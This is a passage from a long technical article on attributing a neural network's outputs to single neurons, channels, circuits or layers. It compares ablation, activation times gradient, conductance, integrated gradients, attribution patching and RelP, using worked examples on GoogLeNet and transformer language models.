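# Attributing a neural network's output to single neurons or to groups of neurons

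## Hidden units, attribution scores and the choice between summary and detail

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. An image classifier, for example, takes in the colour values of a photograph, and its last layer produces a score for each class, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tabby cat". The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. A hidden unit is any part of them that a researcher can score, from one neuron to a whole layer.

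Attribution means estimating how much each part of a system contributed to a particular output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research by what is scored: features of the input (pixels, words), examples in the training data, or components inside the network. Hidden units are components, and a component can be a single neuron or an entire layer.

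Because of that flexibility, researchers must choose how finely to group the neurons. Scoring whole layers gives a handful of uninformative numbers, while scoring every neuron gives tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers for one photograph, too many to read.

### Activations in image networks and in transformers

The usual kind of image network, a convolutional network, applies the same pattern detectors at every place in the image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the result at each layer as a cube of numbers. Two axes of the cube are positions in the image, on a coarse grid. The third axis lists the detectors, which the field calls channels. Each cell holds an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responded at one place. A cell is a neuron, so a channel comprises one neuron per position. (Usage varies, and plenty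 of papers write "neuron" where they mean the whole channel.)

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses layer[x, y, z] for the neuron of channel z at position (x, y) and layer[:, :, z] for the whole channel, where a colon stands for "every value". By the same convention, layer[x, y, :] is everything the layer computes at one position.

The network in both articles is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built for a 2014 image-recognition contest. It takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels and shrinks the grid as it goes deeper. At the module with the label "inception (4d)" the grid is 14 by 14. Four parallel branches feed that module's output, with 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, which makes 528. So the block has 14 × 14 = 196 positions and 528 channels, and

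$$14 \times 14 \times 528 = 103{,}488 \text{ neurons.}$$

Olah et al. call this layer mixed4d and use it for their opening figure. Layers vary considerably in size. Inception (3b), which is nearer the input, has 28 × 28 × 480 = 376,320 neurons, and the last module has 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176.

Most language models use a different architecture, the transformer. The model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to that vector twice. First an attention block, made up of several parallel attention heads, brings in information from other tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each of these neurons' activations by layer, token and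 the neuron's place in the row, and counts the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate items. The token thus corresponds to the position in an image, and the neuron's place in the row corresponds to the channel.

The small language model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), trained on simple children's stories, has 5 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. That makes 40 heads and 40,960 MLP neurons at each token, or about 10.5 million neuron activations over the full context of 256 tokens. (The model's design forces all but 8 neurons per layer to be zero at any one token, which ordinary models don't do.) There are far fewer heads than neurons, but each head contributes a whole vector at each token instead of a single activation, so one score for a head already summarizes many numbers.

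### Activation times gradient, and ablation

The simplest attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, meaning the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose slightly:

$$s_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $y$ is the output the researcher chose to explain, such as the network's raw score for "Labrador retriever".

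In a toy network, the output depends on two neurons, with $y = 3a - 2b$. When $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the output is 4. The gradient for $a$ is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for $b$ is −2, so its score is 1 × −2 = −2. The scores add up to the output, which the first neuron raised by 6 and the second lowered by 2.

Olah and colleagues used this rule in all their 2018 interfaces, mostly for convenience. They saw no clear right answer among the available attribution methods and thought that almost any other could replace this one. Captum, a software library for attribution, offers the same rule as an element-wise product of gradient and activation for a chosen layer. The result has the same shape as the block of activations, with one score per neuron, so adding up the scores is a separate decision. The scores also take little computation, because one backward pass through the network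 gives the gradients of all 103,488 neurons.

Even the simplest rule, using the gradient, needed adjusting to produce sensible pictures for GoogLeNet. The network's max-pooling steps pass on only the largest activation in each small window, which leaves noise and checkerboard patterns in the gradient. When Olah and colleagues scored positions, they therefore shared the gradient among the neurons in a window in proportion to their activations, and cancelled out the checkerboards.

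Ablation is the more direct way to measure a contribution. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing a component and observing what changes. In the toy network, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 6, from 4 to −2, which matches the score.

But "removing" a neuron means putting another number in its place, and the choice of number affects the result. Suppose $a$ averages 1.5 over many inputs. Replacing it with its average lowers the output by only 1.5, because most of its activation on this input is typical of other inputs too. Zero is the simplest replacement, but as Arora and colleagues note, it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers also use the neuron's value on a different input, or add noise. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) divides an ablation method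 into six choices, including the kind of unit, the replacement value and whether to ablate at every token or only at some.

The match between score and ablation in the toy network also depends on the output being a weighted sum. If the output is instead $y = a \times b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, then $y = 6$. Each neuron's score is also 6, and ablating either one to zero does lower the output by 6. But the two scores add up to 12, twice the output. The output needs both neurons, and a list with one number per neuron can't express their joint effect. This effect is an interaction, and it matters again when we count pairs and subsets of neurons.

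### By position, by channel, by neuron

Once every neuron in the block has a score, a researcher can present the scores along any of the block's axes. Olah and colleagues illustrate the options with a photograph of a Labrador retriever, whose floppy ears activate some of GoogLeNet's channels.

Adding the scores of all channels at each position gives

$$S_{x,y} = \sum_z s_{x,y,z}$$

and the result is a heatmap of 196 cells over the photograph. It can reveal that the side of the dog's head mattered. It can't reveal whether the ear, the fur or the snout did the work there, since the network detects all of them around the same place.

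Adding over positions gives one score per channel,

$$S_z = \sum_{x,y} s_{x,y,z}$$

which is a list of 528 detectors. Now the floppy-ear detector appears by name, or rather several do, because GoogLeNet has more than one, and they seem to differ in how droopy or long an ear they respond to and in what surrounds it. What has gone missing is the place. A high score for a floppy-ear channel is compatible with a response to the dog's ear, and equally with a response to a fold in the blanket behind it.

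Leaving the scores alone keeps both facts together: this detector, at this spot, raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by this much.

The heatmap and the channel list together don't contain all the information in the individual neurons' scores. The example below, which uses four neurons and invented scores, shows why.

| | Photo A, head | Photo A, body | Photo B, head | Photo B, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
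| Floppy-ear detector | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fur detector | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In both photos each detector totals 4 and each place totals 4, so the two summaries are the same for both photos. But in photo A the network relied on a floppy ear on the head, which is a good reason for its answer, while in photo B it relied on "floppy ears" on the dog's body. That is a bad reason for a correct answer, and someone debugging the network would want to find it. For the real layer, the two summaries replace 103,488 numbers with 196 + 528 = 724.

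When the user points at a channel, the 2018 interface helps a little by showing a heatmap of where that channel was active. But a neuron can be very active at a place where its gradient is close to zero, in which case it contributed almost nothing to the output. The heatmap therefore doesn't show which activations mattered to the output.

The article warns that attribution can easily produce too much information. Even the list of channels has a long tail of slight contributors that would take a person hours to go through. Summing over positions or channels is "extremely lossy" and can miss important information. Working with individual neurons avoids the loss, but "this explodes the first problem combinatorially". At a minute each, 528 channels take almost nine hours to inspect, while the 103,488 neurons take about 1,725 hours, or 43 working weeks, for one layer and one photograph. The article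 proposes grouping neurons by matrix factorization, which approximates a big table of numbers with a few patterns, but acknowledges that any grouping still trades information for brevity.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

Another way to handle a long list is to report only the few units that a researcher claims explain a behaviour. These units, sometimes together with the connections between them, are called a circuit. Most work on circuits concerns transformers.

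Two tests have become standard, and both measure how much of the behaviour remains after ablation. Faithfulness is the fraction that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and completeness is the fraction that remains when the researcher ablates the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

Korznikov and colleagues gave their small model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and it assigned the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability, searched for a small set that would preserve it, and found a circuit of eleven. With every other MLP neuron set to zero, the probability of "eat" was still 95% of its original value, or about 0.93, so faithfulness is 0.95. It fell to a fifth of its original value, about 0.2, when only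 those eleven were set to zero, so completeness is 0.2. The probability that remained means that neurons outside the circuit can produce some of the behaviour without it.

Such leftovers are common and have a known cause. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), some units are backups that become active only when an ablation disables the primary unit. A search that removes components one at a time if they seem dispensable can remove these backups. The resulting circuit passes the faithfulness test because it contains the primary unit, but it does badly on completeness.

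Figures from different papers don't compare directly, even under the same name. Korznikov and colleagues divide one probability by another. Arora and colleagues first subtract what the model would produce with everything ablated:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the measure of the behaviour, averaged over a set of examples. In their grammar experiments, it is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong verb form ("The parents *are*" against "The parents *is*"). "Nothing" is the model with all its units ablated. Without the subtraction, a circuit would get credit for whatever the model produces in that state. Their formula for completeness is the same, with the model minus the circuit in place of the circuit. They replace activations with averages, whereas Korznikov and colleagues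 replace them with zeros.

Circuits also require a choice between summary and detail. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists sparsity (the fewer units the better) as a third criterion alongside the two tests, and notes that sparser circuits tend to be less faithful.

### What "combinatorial explosion" can mean

People who discuss neuron-level explanations often warn of a combinatorial explosion. The phrase can refer to at least three quantities, which differ so much in size that each is worth calculating for the GoogLeNet layer.

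The smallest count is the number of neurons, which is positions times channels. Going from 528 channels to 103,488 neurons multiplies the list by 196. This is the growth meant in the 2018 article, where the "first problem" that explodes is the amount of information on the screen, and the next paragraph attributes it to "tens of thousands of neurons". (The last two modules of GoogLeNet, with 40,768 and 50,176 neurons, fit that description; mixed4d is somewhat over it.) The article discusses interactions separately, as a possible reason to doubt attribution altogether. By the standards of mathematics, "combinatorially" is a strong word for a multiplication by 196. A computer handles 103,488 scores easily, so the difficulty is entirely for the reader.

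The number of pairs of neurons grows with the square of the number of neurons. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which for mixed4d is about 5.35 billion. Researchers use pairs either to draw the connections of a circuit, by measuring how much one neuron influenced another, or to measure interactions, meaning how much two neurons jointly affected the output, as in the $a \times b$ example. When drawing connections, Arora and colleagues limited the number of pairs by keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, "to keep edge evaluation tractable", and still faced up to 500,000 potential connections per example.

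The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each neuron is either in a set or out of it, so $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, while for the 103,488 neurons of mixed4d the number of subsets has 31,153 digits, far too many for any computer to go through. A circuit is a subset, so finding the best circuit in principle means searching all of them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for a minimal circuit as an intractable combinatorial problem that existing methods only approximate. Butler and colleagues find the same exponential growth in interactions, which can involve any number of units. Shapley values, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory, average over subsets and so have the same problem.

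Even testing a finished circuit can involve too many sets of neurons to check. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* recounts that the first definition of completeness required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any knockout, meaning the removal of any set of units from both. An eleven-neuron circuit has 2,048 such sets, which is few enough to test, but a circuit of 200 neurons has more than $10^{60}$. Researchers could only sample the knockouts. Later work found the samples unreliable, and the field moved towards the simpler test of removing the whole circuit once.

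The larger quantities matter more in some networks than in others. If a network's output were a plain weighted sum of its neurons, the effect of removing any subset would be the sum of its neurons' individual scores, so the list of 103,488 scores would be enough. Subsets need their own scores only when neurons interact. Butler and colleagues assume that influential interactions are few and involve only a few units each. If they are right, a method can look for those interactions and ignore nearly all of the $2^n$ subsets.

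Better algorithms for subsets do not solve the reader's problem from 2018. It nearly disappears in the purpose-built model of Korznikov and colleagues, where 14 of 15 further prompts needed at most 50 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, Arora and colleagues traced a single question, about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, to 257 high-scoring neurons. Although that is a tiny fraction of the model, they judged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

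## Computing a score for every neuron

Ablating a layer's neurons one at a time gives each of them a score, but the network has to run again for every neuron. For GoogLeNet's mixed4d, that means 103,488 forward passes (runs from input to output) per photograph. Language models need far more. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates the number of runs for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so ablating each head at each token takes 120,000 runs. By the same arithmetic, ablating each of its 307,200 MLP neurons at each token takes about 31 million.

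Most other methods replace the repeated runs with gradients, since a backward pass takes only about as much compute as two forward passes. The methods differ in where they evaluate the gradient and what they multiply it by, and these choices can change a neuron's score from zero to the entire output.

In language models, the replacement value usually comes from a second prompt, in a procedure called activation patching. Nanda's example is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". The second prompt changes the later "John" to "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". The researcher copies one activation from one run into the other and records how much the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names changes. Anything the prompts share, such as being in English and calling for a name, stays the same, so the score measures only the activation's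 effect on the choice of name.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the right answer needs both unit A and unit B. Spoiling A alone in the good run destroys the answer, but restoring A alone in the bad run doesn't bring it back. If either unit is enough by itself, restoring A alone brings the answer back, but spoiling A alone doesn't destroy it. A score near zero in one direction is therefore only weak evidence that a unit plays no part.

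### A slope at one point

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a small example of how activation times gradient can fail. A network with input $x$ has a hidden neuron $y = 2x$ and an output $z = \min(y, 1)$. (The article prints "max", but its argument needs "min".) When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ goes from 0 to 2 and $z$ from 0 to 1.

At $x = 1$ the output is at its maximum, so slightly increasing $y$ doesn't change it and the gradient is 0. Activation times gradient is therefore 2 × 0 = 0, even though the input affects the output only through $y$, and ablating $y$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. This saturation is common in real networks, since more evidence doesn't change a detector's output once it is at its maximum.

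The same score can also be far too large. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y = 1.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1. (The article puts the activation just below 1, where the gradient is actually 0. The problem appears just above 1.)

One remedy is to average the gradient over many inputs. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the internal influence of neuron $j$ as

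$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, P(x)\, dx$$

where $F$ is the output, $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is a distribution of inputs that the researcher chooses. If $P$ is a single photograph, this is the ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all photographs of chainsaws, the score indicates which neurons matter for chainsaws in general. $P$ can also cover the steps between a baseline, such as a black image, and the photograph. In the saturation example the gradient is 1 for the first half of those steps and 0 for the second, so the internal influence of $y$ is 0.5.

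Leino and colleagues tested their score on a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, another image classifier. For each class, they kept the neurons with the most positive and the most negative influence and switched off the others. The reduced network recognized 71% of the chainsaws, while the full network recognized 14%, and neither mistook anything else for a chainsaw. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the full network's performance, but when they chose neurons by average activation instead, they needed at least half. The 71% is inflated because they picked the number of neurons that gave the best result for each class. The comparison with average activation still supports a point from the 2018 interfaces, that a very active neuron may contribute little.

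Internal influence does not include the neuron's activation, so it measures a slope rather than an amount. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron $y = -x$ and an output $z = y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1, but the influence of $y$ is +1. This correctly indicates that raising the neuron would raise the output, but it has the wrong sign for the neuron's effect on this input, which was to lower the output.

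### Conductance and why a layer's scores add up

To get an amount, one can multiply each slope by how far the neuron moved. Dhamdhere and colleagues arrived at this through integrated gradients, an earlier method for scoring pixels. It fades the photograph in from the baseline $x'$ to the actual image $x$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1, and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

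with the gradient at the faded image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the output between the baseline and the photograph.

A pixel can affect the output only through the neurons of the hidden layer. The chain rule of calculus splits its gradient accordingly:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

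The conductance of neuron $j$ is the part of all the pixels' scores that goes through that neuron:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This form is slow to compute, and it limited Dhamdhere and colleagues to 100 images in one of their tests. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shorter one. As $\alpha$ grows, each pixel changes at the rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the sum over pixels is just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes:

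$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. At each step it multiplies the neuron's movement by the current slope. Four steps are enough for the saturation example:

| $x$ goes from | Movement of $y$ | Slope of $z$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
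| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The conductance of $y$ is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

That agreement is no accident. Adding the conductances of all neurons in a layer and applying the chain rule again gives

$$\sum_j \text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

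This property is conservation. (Many papers call it completeness, but it has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.)

Conservation also determines how to score a channel, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call a filter. Each filter in mixed4d has 196 neurons, and its conductance is the sum of theirs, so the 528 filter scores still add up to the change in the output. They wouldn't add up to it if each score were the maximum or average of its neurons' conductances.

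The scores add up to the change in the output only when they come from a single layer. The whole change passes through each layer, so adding up the scores of nine successive layers gives nine times the change. The derivation also assumes that the layer is a bottleneck. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) makes this explicit by splitting the network into a first half that computes the layer and a second half that receives only that layer's output. An MLP block in a transformer isn't a bottleneck, since each token's running vector also carries information past it, so the conductances of the block's neurons add up only to the part of the change that went through them.

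Nor does conservation determine each neuron's share. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the total depends only on the two endpoints, but the shares depend on the path between them. Take the product $a \times b$ from the previous section, with both neurons starting at 0 and ending at $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. If they rise together in a straight line, each gets 3 of the 6. If $a$ rises first, it moves while $b$ is still 0 and gets nothing, and $b$ gets all 6. (Neuron Shapley, which averages over subsets of neurons, would also give 3 and 3.)

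To compute conductance, the researcher chooses the path the input takes, and the network determines how each neuron's activation changes along it. A neuron's activation may rise and then fall as the image fades in. If it rises while the slope of the output with respect to it is 1 and falls back while that slope is 0, the neuron ends where it started but has a positive conductance. Resetting it to its baseline activation would then change nothing. Conductance describes the whole passage from the black image to the photograph, so it can differ greatly from the effect of removing the neuron.

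### The 2018 experiments with conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductance for the filters in nine hidden layers of GoogLeNet. For each image, they found that 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters accounted for the classification. When they ablated filters in order of conductance, the predicted class changed after 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten ablations, and none needed more than 16. When they instead ablated the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of the 100 images.

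They also ablated high-scoring filters one at a time and measured the correlation between the filters' scores and the resulting drops in the output, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, GoogLeNet | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
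| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The sentiment network classifies reviews as positive or negative, and there the missing activation factor gave internal influence the wrong sign on the whole.

Activation times gradient, the score that fails in the saturation example, thus did better than conductance. The paper explains that ablating filters one by one is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours scores that use the gradient at the input. This explanation is fair, but the gap still matters to someone who wants to predict what removing a single filter will do, because activation times gradient predicts this better and takes less computation.

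Conductance did better at finding filters that are typical of a class. Filters selected using each score were used to train a simple classifier to tell five classes apart. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the difference shrank to 88% against 84%.

All of these results concern filters, even though the formula scores neurons. Ablating a filter switched off its neurons at every position in the image, so the finding that a handful of filters determines a classification doesn't show how many of each filter's neurons were responsible, or whether some of them counteracted the others.

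Conservation guarantees that the scores in a layer add up to the effect of resetting the entire layer, but not that the scores of a smaller group of neurons add up to the effect of resetting that group. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier and compared the actual change with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the difference from the baseline, a method that does not satisfy conservation. Conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps, and the plain gradient took 14 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that the errors may not be this close on other networks, because the plain gradient suffers from saturation.

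### Moving one neuron or the whole layer

Integrated gradients can also start from the hidden layer. The researcher moves the activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones and ignores how the input would have moved them. Zhang and Wang (2026) distinguish two versions in an appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

One version moves a single unit and holds everything else fixed. With enough steps, the result is exactly what patching that unit would give, because the slopes along a path add up to the difference between its ends. But this takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for one prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task takes about 25 GPU-days.

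The other version moves all units together, so ten steps take ten passes however many units there are, but the scores then include the units' effects on one another. For $a \times b$, moving one neuron at a time from the actual input gives scores of 6 and 6, which are the effects of removing each neuron. Moving both together gives 3 and 3, which divides the output between them. Both versions are called integrated gradients, so a reader has to check which one produced a given list of scores.

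### Attribution patching and RelP

Nanda's attribution patching takes a single step. It estimates the effect of replacing activation $a_j$ with $a_j'$, its value on another prompt, as

$$\hat{\Delta}_j = (a_j' - a_j) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

with the gradient at $a_j$. For a head or another unit with many numbers, one adds up the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all units in the model. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated that this is 30,000 times faster than patching each one. If the replacement value is 0, the formula becomes activation times gradient with a minus sign, so the older score is a special case.

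It has the same weakness. In the saturation example, the gradient at the input gives an effect of 0 and the gradient at the baseline gives 2, but the true effect is 1. Nanda presents the method as a way to find candidates to check with real patches. For that purpose, a missed unit is worse than a false alarm. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause misses.

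Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with another number, the propagation coefficient $\rho_j$:

$$\hat{\Delta}_j^{\text{RelP}} = (a_j' - a_j) \cdot \rho_j$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In practice this is a backward pass with changed rules. Most of the rules treat part of a nonlinear operation as a constant:

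| Operation in the transformer | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Activation function, which multiplies a neuron's input by a factor that depends on it | Hold the factor constant |
| Normalization, which divides a vector by its spread | Hold the spread constant |
| Attention, which mixes tokens with computed weights | Hold the weights constant |
| Gate, which multiplies two signals | Give each signal half |

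In the saturation example, the activation function multiplies $y = 2$ by 0.5 to get 1. Holding that 0.5 constant gives $y$ a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, whereas the gradient gives 0. In the $a \times b$ example, the half rule gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 3 each, which avoids counting the output twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs.

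Someone has to choose a rule for every kind of operation, though, and different choices give different scores. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise object that DeepLIFT, an older method with similar rules, can score two networks differently even if they compute the same function. In their digit classifier, DeepLIFT still had the lowest error of all the methods, 145.7 in the second layer, and took 15 seconds.

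The costs below are for one input and a layer of $n$ neurons, with $S$ steps where a method uses a path.

| Method | Approximate cost | Score of $y$ in the saturation example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $n$ forward passes | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Internal influence from a baseline | $S$ forward, $S$ backward | 0.5 |
| Conductance | $S$ forward, $S$ backward | 1 |
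| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | $nS$ forward, $nS$ backward | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons together | $S$ forward, $S$ backward | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 or 2 |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1 |

### How far off a linear estimate is

Attribution patching assumes that the output follows a straight line as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang write the error of that assumption as

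$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true effect of the patch and $\delta$ is the change in the activation. $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. For example, if the output is $a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3. The slope at the start is 2, so the linear estimate is 2. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 and the corrected estimate is exactly 3.

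A second backward pass through the first one gives the correction without computing all of $H$. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. The correction can overshoot when changes are large. On one task it raised the error on the most important heads from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. The correction also needs a smooth function, so it would do nothing for $\min(y, 1)$, which has a kink but no curvature on either side.

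Nanda found early on that attribution patching works for "small" activations, such as the output of one head, and fails for "big" ones, such as the residual stream, a token's running vector. Zhang and Wang measured the error in more detail by comparing the estimates with real patches, mostly on factual prompts with one token replaced at random. The table gives the median relative error across the models they tested.

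| Unit | Linear estimate | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Attention head | 4–7% | 1% |
| Output of a whole MLP block | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream at one layer | 42–45% | 14% |

Size alone can't explain the differences in error, although the biggest units have the biggest errors. A head outputs a whole vector, but its error is about the same as that of a single neuron after its activation function. The error for a single neuron before its activation function is almost as large as the error for the residual stream.

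Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched unit and little to the curvature of the unit's own activation function. They found almost no correlation between the two kinds of curvature, and correcting with the activation function's curvature alone made the estimates much worse. For single neurons, however, their own table suggests the opposite. Patching a neuron's input and patching its output to match have exactly the same effect on everything that follows, so the later layers can't explain why one estimate is off by 35% and the other by 4%. The only difference between the two is the activation function. The correction they tried also leaves out the slope of the output with respect to the neuron, so its failure is weak evidence for their explanation. Whatever the cause, it is better to score neurons after the activation function.

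The median error over all units can hide large errors on the most important ones, because most units have very little effect. For Pythia-410M's heads on factual prompts, the median error was 4%, but the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects was 69% of the range of true effects. The correction lowered that average only to 66%. In GPT-2 Small, on the task with the two names, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

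To find such cases without patching everything, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the linear estimate. For that head, the correction was 1.32 times as large as the estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all units, and about two thirds of those were false alarms.

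Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) improve neuron scores with less computation in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They observed that the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a given prompt. Their method patches 64 neurons, takes the median error and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount. It then patches the 192 neurons with the highest estimates. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. The errors below are for the task with the two names, as a share of the summed sizes of all true effects.

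| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| The same correction in four steps | 1.31% | 132 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, one at a time | 1.31% | 74 |
| Patching 256 neurons and shifting the rest | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The exact patches run in large batches, and in another timing, one second-order correction took as long as about 15 of them. At 125 seconds per layer, exact scores for all 42 layers would take about an hour and a half per prompt. That is practical for studying one puzzling output, but a study of thousands of prompts still has to rely on estimates.

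## Choosing the unit: neurons, layer outputs or learned features

All the scores in the previous section are defined for a given list of neurons. But a layer computes a vector, and each neuron's activation is one coordinate of that vector. Choosing different axes changes the coordinates and therefore the individual scores, but not their total.

### What happens to the scores when the axes turn

Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1), and the gradients of the output with respect to them are (1, −1). Activation times gradient gives scores of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. The second row of the table gives the same two vectors in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees.

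| | Activations | Gradients | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| Turned axes | (2.83, −1.41) | (0, −1.41) | 0 and 2 | 2 |

Along the original axes, the first unit raised the output and the second lowered it. After the axes were turned, the first unit had no effect and no unit lowered the output.

The total stays the same because it is the dot product of the activations $a$ and the gradients $g$. A rotation $R$ turns both vectors in the same way, and $R^\top R$ is the identity, so

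$$(Ra)^\top (Rg) = a^\top R^\top R\, g = a^\top g$$

The same is true of ablation. Setting the whole layer to zero has the same effect whichever axes are used. If the output is $a_1 - a_2$, setting only the first unit to zero lowers the output by 3 in the original coordinates but doesn't change it in the rotated ones.

A researcher can even choose an axis that points along the activation vector. One unit then has an activation of 3.16 and gets the entire score of 2, while every other unit has an activation of exactly 0. This works for any layer on any one input. Finding a short list of important units is therefore trivial if the researcher can choose new axes for each input, and a neuron-by-neuron explanation needs a reason to prefer the network's own coordinates.

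### Privileged bases

The architecture can supply that reason. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models (2024)* starts from a network with no activation function, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. One can insert a rotation $O$ after the first matrix and undo it before the second:

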